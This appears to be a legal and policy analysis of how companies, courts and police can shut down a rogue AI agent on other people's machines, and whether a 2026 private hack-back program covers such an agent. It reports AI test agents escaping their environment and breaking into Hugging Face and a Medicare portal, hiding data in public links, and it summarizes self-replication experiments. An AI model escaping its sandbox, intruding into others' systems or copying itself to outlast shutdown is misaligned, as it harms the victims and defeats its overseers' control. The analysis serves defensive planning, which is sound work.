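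Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* on July 16 and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on July 27. The act would also have protected the company from lawsuits if it had privately sent Modal, the link services or an AI developer the addresses and account names that the agents were using. This permission to share may have been as useful as the permission to run defensive measures, because the attack was spread over so many companies and each recipient could have acted on its own systems.

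### Did the own-network limit do much harm?

Slow detection hurt Hugging Face more than the legal limit did. The company could lawfully have taken the measures that ended the intrusion on Monday as early as Saturday. If it had isolated the first machine within an hour of the agents' first command there, it would probably have prevented most of what followed, since the agents needed several more hours to gain administrator-level access. They had stolen some credentials by then and might have found another way in, but Hugging Face would have had a much smaller problem.

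Permission to enter other people's computers would not have helped Hugging Face while it was unaware of the attack. On Monday the company might have used it to shut down the container on Modal. That would have deprived the agents of a useful base, but they already had other relays and storage sites. They had also been rebuilding their tools regularly, since each sandbox started from scratch. Shutting down the container would not have stopped the models themselves, which ran in OpenAI's data center.

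Hugging Face did not know where the models were. On July 16 it could not say whether the agents ran on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or on an open-weight model with no restrictions. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a frontier lab, one of the developers of the most advanced models. The suspicion was correct, but there are several such labs. If Hugging Face had struck back at the wrong one, it would have damaged an innocent party and left the agents running. Even a strike on the right lab could have destroyed evidence that OpenAI later used to explain the attack.

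OpenAI could have lawfully stopped the agents at once, but for more than a week it did not know it needed to, even though it had received warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity linked to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5 investigators found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI rebuilt the system and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, the day before the agents got out again. Muncaster reports that OpenAI's response team had not known about the message board the agents were using to cooperate.

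OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the ExploitGym test, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. When they called Hugging Face about the credentials, the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same attack. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server and the Organization 1 account in its own investigation.

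It isn't clear when Hugging Face first noticed that name. If it already had the name on July 17, the two companies could have made the connection three days earlier by sharing what they knew, and the act would have protected the exchange. The delay did little further damage to Hugging Face, which had already removed the agents. But others were still at risk because OpenAI had not yet stopped the tests. On July 19, agents in those tests were breaking into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

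The own-network limit did matter for material the agents left elsewhere. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation from September, found that the agents had stored pieces of code and stolen data in almost a million web links. The investigators decoded more than 80,000 attack programs and messages from these links, which had been public for over two months and included Hugging Face's keys.

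Hugging Face had no right to delete these links from another company's service. It had already protected itself from the worst consequence by revoking the keys in July, which made every copy useless. It could not revoke the descriptions of its internal systems, which it asked the investigators to redact. The lack of a right to delete the links seems to have left a gap in protection for those descriptions. Such a right would not have been enough by itself, because Hugging Face did not know about this collection until the investigators told it on September 21, although it knew that the agents had used link services.

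Other firms might not be able to remove attacking agents as Hugging Face did. The company had skilled engineers, enough hardware to run a large model, and control over part of the channel through which the agents received commands. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, so they had little reason to destroy anything. An agent attempting sabotage could have done lasting damage in the two and a half days before the company cut it off, and the own-network limit would have contributed little to that damage.

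An earlier breach went unnoticed by its victim for far longer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australian agencies do not operate under the 2015 act, but an American company in the same position would have been free to close the flaw and replace its passwords, though for three months it would not have known that it needed to.

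## Who else can shut down an AI on third-party infrastructure, and how quickly?

The hospital in the earlier example has no right to enter the accounting firm's server, even while an AI agent is attacking from it. Several others can act against the agent or authorize the hospital to do so. If the firm rents the server, the cloud provider can switch it off. If the agent's model runs in its developer's data center, the developer can stop answering the agent's requests. The firm can let the hospital in by signing a form. A judge can order the seizure of web addresses the agent relies on, and the FBI can get a warrant to remotely delete programs from other people's computers. Some of these steps take minutes once someone decides to act, but one recent FBI operation took more than four months.

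### The host switches off its own machine

A cloud provider may stop an agent running on its hardware because the 2015 act lets any company apply defensive measures to its own systems. Its terms of service normally also let it suspend a customer whose server is attacking others. The contract is probably more useful to the provider than the act, because the act doesn't block lawsuits over defensive measures. A provider that disconnects an innocent customer by mistake will want to point to a clause that allowed the suspension.

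The victim usually has to start the process by sending the provider the attacking address, the exact time of the attack and a sample of the traffic. The provider needs the exact time because a cloud address can pass from one customer to another within a day. Once it knows which customer had the address, it checks its own records and suspends the virtual server, which is better than erasing it because the evidence is preserved. A careful provider also looks for other servers rented with the same login or payment card.

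All of this can take minutes if someone at the provider reads the complaint at once and believes it. The act does not require anyone to do so. The provider also has good reason to check first, because anyone could send a false complaint to take a competitor's website offline.

Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) describes how a criminal group got around this kind of control. From May 2025 the group sold a service that signed malicious programs to look like legitimate software. It obtained the signing credentials by opening hundreds of Microsoft accounts under false identities. Microsoft disabled accounts and revoked certificates, which it could do because it owned the signing tool. In February 2026 the group moved to virtual machines at other hosting companies. On May 19, when a court unsealed its lawsuit against the group, Microsoft announced that it had taken hundreds of those machines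 offline. Changing hosts had gained the group about three months, and it was already trying to move its customers to another company's signing service.

If the accounting firm keeps its server in its own office, no cloud provider can shut it down. The firm's internet provider can still cut the firm's connection, since that is a measure on the provider's own network. This would stop the agent from attacking anyone outside the firm, but the agent might keep running, and the accountants would lose their email.

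### The developer cuts off the model

A developer that runs the model on its own machines can stop every agent that depends on the model, wherever the agents' other programs run. It has the same legal basis as the host, because it is acting on its own systems and its usage terms normally forbid break-ins.

To cut off the agent, the developer has to match the attack to an account, an access key or one of its own internal tests. It then cancels the key or stops the test, and looks for similar requests from other accounts in case the agent has stolen more than one. A victim can speed up the search by sending the developer any account names or prompts it has found.

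The cutoff is nearly instant, but a developer may be slow to recognize the need for it. In July, OpenAI took more than a week to connect its test with the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had a similar blind spot. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. A developer that believes a test is isolated has little reason to look for victims outside it.

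An agent can also outlast the cutoff by installing a different model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told commercial models to break into a test machine and install a working copy of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 on it. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Anthropic could not have stopped the copy by closing the account afterward, because the copy ran entirely on the compromised machine. A developer therefore has to act before the agent installs a replacement.

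If the agent runs on an open-weight model from the start, the model's developer can't shut it off. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, contrasts open-weight models that have a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) with the largest models, some of which may have more than 5 trillion. The largest models need a data center, which makes them easier to monitor and shut down. The developer's cutoff is therefore most useful against the most capable models, but open-weight models are improving too.

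A criminal service can also spread its work over several AI developers. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* that EvilTokens, which helped fraudsters search stolen email accounts, drew on multiple AI models. OpenAI helped Microsoft disrupt the service, but an agent that uses models from several developers can keep working until all of them have cut it off.

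### The owner consents, preferably in advance

The accounting firm can unplug its server. If the firm doesn't know how to remove the agent, it can give the hospital written consent to do so. That consent brings the hospital's work within the 2015 act and makes the access lawful under the CFAA.

Finding the owner during an attack is the hard part. The hospital may know only the server's internet address. The firm's internet provider knows who uses that address but may refuse to say. Once the hospital has a name, someone has to telephone the firm and ask a stranger for permission to log in to its server, a request a fraudster would also make. At night or on a weekend, there may be nobody to answer the phone.

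Asking owners one by one becomes impossible when there are many of them. The French security company Sekoia faced this problem with PlugX, a spying program that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had spread partly through USB drives. Sekoia gained control of one of the program's command and control servers in 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. Infected machines around the world then contacted Sekoia's server for commands, and Sekoia could have sent them all PlugX's built-in command to delete itself. Security Affairs reported nearly 2.5 million infections in more than 170 countries, and said Sekoia let national authorities decide whether to do so because of the legal risk.

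Thirty-four countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 were interested in deletion, and ten went ahead with it under the supervision of French prosecutors and police. The campaign sent 59,475 deletion payloads to 5,539 addresses. Heise online's *Botnet Plug-X* reported that Germany only told owners that they had a problem. Sekoia's caution seems right, and an American company in its place would have had to worry about the CFAA's damage offense.

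A company can avoid the search for the owner by getting consent before anything happens. The hospital could put a clause in its contracts with suppliers, for example, and an industry group could make one a condition of membership. A single sentence might satisfy the act, but a clause that people can rely on in an emergency needs to say more:

- which systems it covers, and that the signer has authority over them;
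- who may act, including contractors, and whether software may act without a person's approval;
- what triggers the permission, such as a reasonable suspicion that an intruder controls a machine, and who decides that it has happened;
- which measures the responder may take, from isolating a machine or stopping a program to copying logs and deleting files, and which ones need a further call;
- that the measures protect the owner's own rights or property, as the act requires;
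- what the responder may do with personal information and private messages it comes across;
- how soon the owner must hear about it, when the consent ends and how to withdraw it;
- who pays if the responder breaks something.

If the accounting firm rents its server, the cloud provider should sign the consent too. A consent that covers only the firm's own server does not authorize access to the payroll service for which the agent has stolen a login.

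An AI agent that has taken control of the firm's email could send the hospital a message withdrawing the firm's consent. The clause should therefore make a withdrawal valid only if a person named in the clause confirms it by telephone or in person. It should also state that the consent stands whether or not the 2015 act is in force.

Even with legal permission, the hospital needs a way to log in to the supplier's systems. The parties could create an emergency account in advance, which would let the hospital respond within minutes, but an intruder at the hospital could then use that account to reach every supplier that had signed. Keeping the account disabled until the supplier or its cloud provider turns it on would be safer but somewhat slower.

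Standing consent also covers only the machines of owners who have signed, and an agent is likely to turn up on the server of a firm that has no dealings with the hospital. Cloud providers, internet providers and security contractors could cover more machines with such clauses, since each already has contracts with thousands of owners.

### A court orders the seizure of domains or servers

A company with sufficient losses can also sue in federal court for an injunction under the CFAA. It files a complaint, often against people it can't yet name, and asks the court to keep it sealed so that the defendants have no time to move. The judge may grant a temporary restraining order, normally for up to 14 days, without hearing from the defendants. After a hearing, the judge can replace it with a longer injunction. These orders can require other companies to hand over or disable domains, the names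 that programs look up to find a server. Once a domain is handed over, programs that look it up reach the victim's server instead of the intruder's.

The disruption of EvilTokens, a cybercrime service, is a recent example with a well-documented timeline. According to *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* (Kapko, 2026), the service opened in February 2026, and about 1,000 criminals used it. Investigators linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organizations. Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a nonprofit for the health sector, sued. Acting on a court order on September 15, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled more than 175 supporting domains (Greig reports 150). London police, who had received information from Microsoft in August, arrested two men on September 18.

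The service had therefore run for about seven months before the seizure. Most of the time in these cases seems to go into noticing the operation, working out how it fits together and collecting the evidence, so the court was probably not the main cause of that delay. Microsoft filed its suit against Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords, on May 13, 2025 (Microsoft, *Disrupting Lumma Stealer*), and announced the results eight days later (Microsoft, *The Digital Crimes Unit*). Tycoon 2FA, a service for getting past login checks, had been active since at least 2023 when Microsoft seized 330 of its domains in March 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

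These times are also close to the best any private company can achieve. EvilTokens was the 40th court-authorized disruption by Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, whose lawyers and investigators do little else, and a hospital suing for the first time would take longer.

Even a company that hosts AI services may want a court's help. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how Microsoft obtained a restraining order and an injunction that let it seize a website on which a network misusing generative AI depended.

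A US order doesn't bind a foreign hosting company with no US presence, so the victim may have to go to a court where the host is. Microsoft did this in January 2026 against RedVDS, which rented virtual computers to criminals through a British provider. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* calls it the first major legal action by Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit outside the United States. By March RedVDS had lost more than 95 percent of its infrastructure, according to Technology Record's *Microsoft leads global coalition in coordinated attack against Tycoon 2FA*. This worked because British courts will act quickly and British hosts obey them.

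A rogue AI would complicate such a suit, because a court cannot treat a program as a defendant. The victim can sue unnamed persons while investigators don't know who is behind an attack. But if it turns out that nobody was directing the AI, the only possible defendants left are the developer, which may have lost control of it, and the owner of the hijacked server. A judge might still order a host to disconnect the server, but the victim's lawyers would have to explain why an owner who has broken no law should lose the use of it, and that argument could take longer than the usual one against criminals.

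Seizing a domain also works only if the agent needs one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages through public websites that many other people use, and a judge would be very unlikely to seize a whole text-sharing site to stop them. The court could order the site to remove specific accounts or links, but the site could do that sooner without an order. An agent whose model runs on the hijacked machine may need no outside server.

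### Police delete the program under a warrant

Unlike the hospital, the FBI may alter a program on someone else's computer without the owner's permission if it has a search warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A judge can normally authorize searches only in the judge's own district, which is enough for one server at one accounting firm. If hijacked computers are in at least five districts and the FBI is investigating a violation of the CFAA's damage offense, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) lets a single magistrate judge authorize remote searches nationwide. The committee that drafted the rule had botnets (networks of hijacked computers under common control) in mind, according to a Justice Department court filing. A companion provision covers computers whose location someone has hidden by technical means.

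The FBI used Rule 41(b)(6)(B) to remove the PlugX malware from American computers. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, which an FBI agent swore in December 2024 to obtain the ninth warrant, describes the steps. French police had access to the command and control server. Whenever an infected computer contacted it, the FBI would ask for the computer's address, check that it was in the United States and send the self-delete command. The command stopped PlugX and deleted its files, and the FBI's tests had found that it left legitimate files alone. The affidavit describes the deletion as a seizure of evidence and of the tools of a crime, which let the FBI use a rule about searches to repair people's computers.

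The FBI repeatedly renewed its 14-day warrant from August 28, 2024, until January 3, 2025. It asked the court to let it delay telling the computers' owners until January 11, because publicity might have led the hackers to change their malware, PlugX. The FBI then notified the owners through their internet providers. The Justice Department announced in January that the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. At least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses over a year, so the two figures don't give a success rate.

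Most of the delay came before the case reached a judge. The agent could swear the affidavit by telephone, so an urgent warrant might take only hours. But Sekoia had controlled the server since 2023, and the first American warrant came in August 2024. The FBI says it had seen PlugX since at least 2012. PlugX was also unusually easy to remove, because its developers had included a way to delete it.

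Investigators can't count on an AI agent having such a command. The FBI can write its own, as it did in Operation Masquerade, which the Justice Department announced in April 2026. Russian military intelligence had been hijacking TP-Link routers since at least 2024 and had redirected some of their traffic. The FBI sent compromised routers in more than 23 states commands that collected evidence, restored the proper settings and blocked the hackers' way in. It had tested the commands extensively on the affected models, and owners could undo the changes by resetting their routers. That preparation is practical for one manufacturer's routers but would be much harder for an agent that ran on many kinds of machine and changed its programs from one to the next.

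The CFAA's damage offense depends on a person's intent, so there may be no violation to investigate if an agent escaped by accident and no human directs it. This will rarely matter at the start, when investigators can't rule out a human attacker and need only probable cause, but it could matter once a developer has publicly explained that its model escaped by mistake. A judge would probably look for a way to grant the warrant, but Congress could remove the doubt with a short amendment.

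### Can an AI get and keep computers of its own?

Stopping one machine ends the attack only if the agent can't easily get another. Over about 18 months, AI models have become much better in tests at getting new machines.

In 2025 Black and colleagues tested five leading models in *RepliBench* on 86 tasks covering parts of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and continuing to run on it. The models could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some providers require and to set up copies that would last. The paper concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time.

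Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence a year later. The models had to break into a machine, copy a model to it and get the copy working. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent, as mentioned above. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B, which can run on a single high-end chip, copied itself in 33 percent. In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen once, on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, and its copies then spread to Finland and India. The three transfers took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help.

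The researchers had made this easy. Each target had one simple flaw and no defenses, the machines in the chain all had powerful chips, and they prompted the model to replicate. The accounting firm's server probably has no such chip. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert named Watkins, who pointed out that a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and that copying it across a monitored network would look suspicious. This objection is sound for a well-run company but weaker for a small office where nobody watches the traffic. An agent that uses a stolen account at an AI developer also doesn't need to copy a model at all.

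Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether cheap household devices would be enough for an AI to replicate itself. At Anthropic, they split Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, where it ran slowly. On a simulated network of eight devices, the larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect smaller models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

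Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, said on X that the experiment had been "engineered to succeed". Nolan quotes his reasons, which were that the testing software launched the programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. Kurtzer is right that the experiment does not show an AI spreading through real homes. The result is still informative about the later steps, since many real devices have weak passwords or none.

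There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. AI agents have broken out of test environments and into other organizations' systems, but *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) describes a full escape, in which a model keeps running beyond anyone's control, as still hypothetical in October 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's machines and accounts for days while their models stayed in OpenAI's data center. Cutting off the model has therefore remained possible in the real incidents so far, but the laboratory tests suggest that this may not last.

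### Four places an agent might be

The right route depends on where the agent runs and, even more, on where its model is. The times below are rough estimates from the cases above, counted from when the victim identifies the machine.

| Where the agent runs | What works best | How fast | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperative US cloud | The provider suspends the virtual server | Minutes to hours, or days if the complaint waits in a queue | Developer cutoff if the model is hosted; a court order or search warrant |
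| A small firm's hijacked server | The owner unplugs it or consents to help | Minutes with standing consent and access; otherwise hours to days | The internet provider cuts the connection; a search warrant |
| A foreign host that ignores complaints | Developer cutoff if the model is hosted; otherwise a court or the police in the host's country | Minutes to days for the developer; weeks to months for a court, if one will act | Seizing domains registered in the US; blocking the host's addresses |
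| Copies spread over many machines | Developer cutoff if all the copies use one hosted model; otherwise police operations in many countries | Minutes to days for the developer; months for the police | Owners and manufacturers clean and repair devices; some copies survive |

A US cloud provider controls the hardware, so an uncooperative customer is only a small obstacle to shutting down an AI. The most likely failure is that the agent moves to another host before the provider acts. The provider can still tell the new host what to look for if it knows where the agent has gone.

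The accounting firm's response depends on reaching someone there who can make a decision. The firm's internet provider is a reasonable fallback because it already has the firm's name and telephone number. The provider may hesitate to cut off a whole business on a stranger's word, so a call from the FBI would help even without a warrant.

An agent on the foreign host is harder to shut down. If it runs there on a published model, no American company can lawfully switch it off, and a Rule 41 warrant gives the FBI no authority over another country's police or courts. American network operators can block the host's addresses, but the agent can evade the block by relaying its attacks through a machine somewhere else. The victim then depends on foreign officials or on operations by its own government, including any carried out by hired contractors.

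Many copies are the worst case, because each copy with its own model can carry on without the others. According to a study of an AI worm quoted at Schneier on Security (2026), "no single point of control can be taken offline". Conventional botnets usually have such a point. In March 2026 the authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, hundreds of thousands of them in the United States, the Justice Department reported. The American warrants seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure behind the attacks, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Such seizures can leave millions of infected devices with nobody to command them, but they would not stop a device that carried its own model.

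Police would have to clean such devices faster than the AI copied itself. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of small models to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, 1,000 copies would become about 1,260 after one day, so police would have to remove about 260 a day to keep the number level. The American PlugX operation cleaned an average of 33 computers a day. The FBI could clean a computer only when it contacted the server, and a better channel would allow a faster pace. But a set of independent copies might have no common channel, and an unchecked population would grow about 25-fold during each 14-day warrant.

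Manufacturers may be better placed than police for this work. A company that sends automatic updates to its TV boxes can repair the flaw on all of them within days, if its terms with the owners allow it. The cheapest devices, which are the ones in Anthropic's experiment, often get no updates. A copy that survived on one of them could reinfect any neighboring device whose owner had cleaned it without repairing the flaw.

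## Does the 2026 program for private cyber operations cover a rogue AI?

On August 12, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a program in which vetted American companies break into and disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The program is the closest the United States has come to letting a private company shut down an AI on a foreign server whose host ignores complaints. Its definitions cover an AI that a foreign gang uses as a tool, but not one that has escaped from a US laboratory onto a US cloud. They probably also exclude an AI that nobody directs, wherever it runs.

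### What the memorandum authorizes

The president's order, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), puts the National Coordination Center in charge of the program. The center is part of a federal task force against organized crime. Two executive directors oversee the program, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. To take part, a private US company must pass vetting and sign a contract with either department.

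Participating companies may conduct two kinds of operation. In a cyber surveillance operation, a company secretly enters a computer without its owner's permission, mainly to collect information. In a cyber effects operation, it manipulates, disrupts or destroys a system or the data on it. Copying an AI agent's prompt log from a foreign server would be surveillance, and killing the agent's process there would be an effects operation. A company that did either on its own would normally violate the CFAA.

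Both kinds of operation must target a "cyber-enabled transnational criminal organization". The memorandum defines this as any foreign group that conducts cyber-enabled crime against the US government, a US person or US interests, unless the group is an institutional part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026) gives ransomware, phishing and economic espionage as typical examples. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), is mostly about scams and sextortion. Neither White House document mentions an AI system as an attacker, though the memorandum also has a classified annex.

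### One operation, step by step

Suppose a foreign ransomware gang is using an AI agent to attack the hospital from a server abroad. The hospital does not want to become a government contractor, but it can sign a commercial agreement with a participating company and give that company the addresses, program files and records collected during the attack. The company must disclose the agreement to the National Coordination Center.

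The hospital takes a small legal risk by handing over this information. Chertoff and Cooper (2026) point out in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that the memorandum gives victims no new protection for sharing. The 2015 act could protect the hospital, but only if the hospital follows the act's rules and the act is still in force.

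The company then uses a standard template to write a proposal, which the memorandum calls an operations package. Officials check it against the plans of other agencies, including the State Department and the intelligence services, in case one of them is already watching the same server. They must also decide whether the target is a foreign criminal group, using a framework that must conform to the classified annex. If the operation is directed at a US person or raises constitutional questions, the Justice Department reviews it, and the government must obtain any necessary court approval before the operation begins.

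The two directors consult each other, and the company may act only after it receives written approval and direction. The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone or would count as a use of force under international law. The company works on the government's behalf and under its supervision throughout.

Suppose the company enters the foreign server and follows the agent's connection to another machine, which turns out to be the accounting firm's server in Ohio. The company must then stop the operation, carry out "minimization procedures" (in surveillance law, these limit what an agency keeps and shares about Americans) and immediately notify the National Coordination Center, which tells the Justice Department. The same duties apply if the company unintentionally targets a machine abroad that a US person controls. Cooper and Chertoff find it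 unclear what the Justice Department would do next, or what remedy the accounting firm would have.

The memorandum also lets the departments require a company to keep a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaches its contract. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) instead lists the bond among the program's fixed requirements. The $1 million is a minor cost for a large defense contractor, but it could keep out some of the small specialist firms that the memorandum is meant to attract.

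### What has happened since August

The directors had 60 days, until October 11, to establish operating procedures, and they can't approve an operation that doesn't comply with those procedures. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that on October 15 the administration was still moving to staff the program's leadership and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies, so it is doubtful that the procedures were ready on time.

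The government does not appear to have published any procedures by early December. It may never publish them, since the memorandum does not require publication and parts of the procedures depend on the classified annex. The directors must report on the program's status within 180 days, by February 8, 2027, but that report goes to two White House officials.

Soon after the memorandum came out, CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* said the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break the effort". Payment is one of those details. Federal law generally prevents agencies from accepting free work, so Cooper and Chertoff expect the government to address payment when it invites companies to apply. They think the likeliest applicants are defense and intelligence contractors and small firms that specialize in offensive hacking. Earlier administration statements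 had suggested that victims themselves might be allowed to hack back.

### Does the government's authority protect the company?

The CFAA does not prohibit "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a federal, state or local law enforcement agency, or of a US intelligence agency. The FBI can rely on this exception when it enters a computer under a warrant. The 2026 program extends the same reasoning to contractors. The memorandum describes their work as part of "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations carried out by Federal law enforcement", wording that closely follows the statute.

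It is unsettled whether the exception covers a private company, and no prosecution or civil suit has tested it. According to ComplexDiscovery, the answer depends on whether the operation is the agency's activity or the company's. The statute does not require agency employees to carry out the activity, which helps the companies, but it also doesn't mention private parties working under federal direction. Cooper and two colleagues had raised the problem in March, five months before the memorandum.

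The argument for coverage seems fairly strong when a company does exactly what the written approval describes. The government chose the target, gave the order and supervised the work, so it is natural to call the operation the government's activity. The argument is much weaker if the company goes beyond the approval, because the extra activity is not "lawfully authorized".

In practice, civil suits are a greater danger than federal prosecution. The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute a company for an operation it approved, but the owner of a damaged server has no similar reason not to sue. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026) reads the memorandum as offering immunity from federal prosecution but no protection against civil suits. A plaintiff suing under the CFAA, however, must show a violation of the statute, so if the exception applies, it defeats the civil claim as well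 as the criminal charge. Cooley notes that the company might still have to litigate the exception's scope at its own expense.

The exception also applies only to the CFAA, so an owner could still sue under state law, for example for damage to property. Government contractors have some immunity from such suits, but Cooper and Chertoff explain that the Supreme Court recently limited it to conduct that the government specifically ordered or authorized. State prosecutors could also bring charges. Federal officers are immune from state criminal charges for performing their federal duties, but it is unclear whether contractors are.

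A US contract also cannot protect a company from foreign hacking laws. Cooley warns that a participating company could face prosecution or lawsuits in any country where it takes action against a server. Its employees might have to be careful about where they travel.

These risks are higher when the target is a rogue AI. A criminal gang may own or rent some of its servers and is unlikely to sue, but a rogue AI usually runs on an innocent party's machine, so almost every operation against it affects a potential plaintiff. An AI that moves between countries also subjects the company to more legal systems. A company pursuing the model that spread across four countries in the experiment by Air and colleagues would have to consider the criminal laws of the three foreign countries, and would need further authorization before acting against the American machine.

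### An AI run by a foreign criminal group

The program clearly covers the ransomware gang's agent, because the gang is a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans and the agent is one of its tools. The directors could approve an operation to read the agent's instructions, delete its programs or disable the server that relays its commands. The definition of surveillance refers to entering systems without permission from their "owner or operator", and doesn't require the gang to own them. The memorandum therefore seems to allow an operation on a foreign bystander's hijacked server, as long as the operation is directed against the gang.

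The agent is not strictly a rogue AI while the gang controls it. If the gang loses control and the agent keeps attacking hospitals, the directors could still plausibly treat its attacks as part of the gang's crime. That becomes harder if the attacks continue after the police arrest the whole gang, because the definition covers a group that "conducts" crime, in the present tense.

A gang's links to its government can also complicate an operation. *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes how hard it is to separate criminal hackers from the state in Russia. Under the memorandum, officials are to assume that a group does not belong to a foreign government, or work wholly under its direction, unless "clear intelligence" connects them. This keeps the program usable when those links are unclear, but a mistake could be serious. Steptoe's *Private Sector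 Hackers* warns that poorly managed operations could escalate the attacks that US adversaries conduct together with criminals.

### An AI that escaped from a US laboratory onto a US cloud

This AI falls outside the program on nearly every point. No foreign group is involved, and the server is in the United States. The laboratory is a US person, a term that normally includes companies incorporated in the United States, and the cloud provider probably is one too. A participating company that came across the AI during an operation against a foreign gang would have to stop.

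The exclusion does little harm, because the cloud provider, the laboratory and the FBI can all act without the program. The harder problem is that a victim may not know it is dealing with an American AI, as Hugging Face did not in July. If the program had existed then, a participating company might have suspected a foreign gang and proposed an operation. The directors would have had little evidence of one, so the rule that they may approve only operations against foreign criminal groups could have prevented a government-approved attack on an American company.

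The memorandum's protection is less certain for servers in a US cloud provider's data center abroad. The memorandum protects systems abroad that are "under the control of" a US person. The provider controls the hardware, but its customer, or an intruder who has taken over the customer's account, controls the virtual server. If the directors read the phrase broadly, participating companies would need further authorization to enter a large share of the world's rented servers. That would matter little where the American provider is willing to suspend the server.

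### An AI that nobody directs, on foreign servers

A victim would most want the program's help against an AI with no human principal, since there may be no developer able to cut off the model and no host willing to cooperate. Coverage depends on whether an AI alone can be a "foreign group" that "conducts cyber-enabled crime".

A lawyer arguing that the program covers a rogue AI could start with the word "group", which the memorandum does not define or limit to people. Several hundred agents that divide up work and exchange messages, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did, act like a group in some respects. The memorandum's purpose of protecting Americans from foreign cyberattacks would also apply.

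The rest of the definition weighs against covering a rogue AI. It defines a type of criminal "organization" and separates criminal groups from institutions of foreign governments, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of bodies made up of people, and a single agent is not a group. An AI also cannot commit a crime under present law, which punishes people and companies, so if no person intended the attacks, it's hard to say that anyone is conducting crime.

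Another problem is that the memorandum doesn't explain what makes a group "foreign." For a group of people, officials can look at the members' nationality or at where the group is based. An AI has no nationality, and the place where it runs may change several times a day. If an American company trained a model that now runs on a hijacked server in Finland, officials could call it foreign because of its location or American because of its origin.

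The program probably does not cover an AI acting alone. Officials could try to avoid the problem by naming a human group as the target, but it would be hard to find one that qualifies. The owner of the hijacked server has done nothing wrong, and a foreign developer that lost control of its model by accident is not a criminal organization.

This gap might not matter much in the first days of an attack. Officials who see ransomware coming from a foreign server will reasonably suspect a gang, and the memorandum does not set a public standard of proof. But while the memorandum contains a presumption that a known group is independent of a government, it contains no presumption that a foreign group exists. Once the evidence showed that nobody was directing the AI, the directors would have no proper basis for approving further operations.

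The president could extend the program to AI systems without Congress by adding them to the definition in a new memorandum. The CFAA's exception is not obviously too narrow for this, because it covers "protective" activity as well as investigations. The agencies would still need lawful authority to enter the servers, and the companies would still face the same doubts about liability.

### Can approval keep up with an agent?

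The memorandum sets no deadline for a decision and no faster procedure for emergencies. The directors must review every package after officials have checked it for conflicts with other agencies. Cooper and Chertoff note that the first Trump administration abolished an earlier interagency process for cyber operations in 2018 so that military commanders could act more freely. They think that by adding the new checks, the government may be acknowledging that it needs to move more slowly when it brings in private companies.

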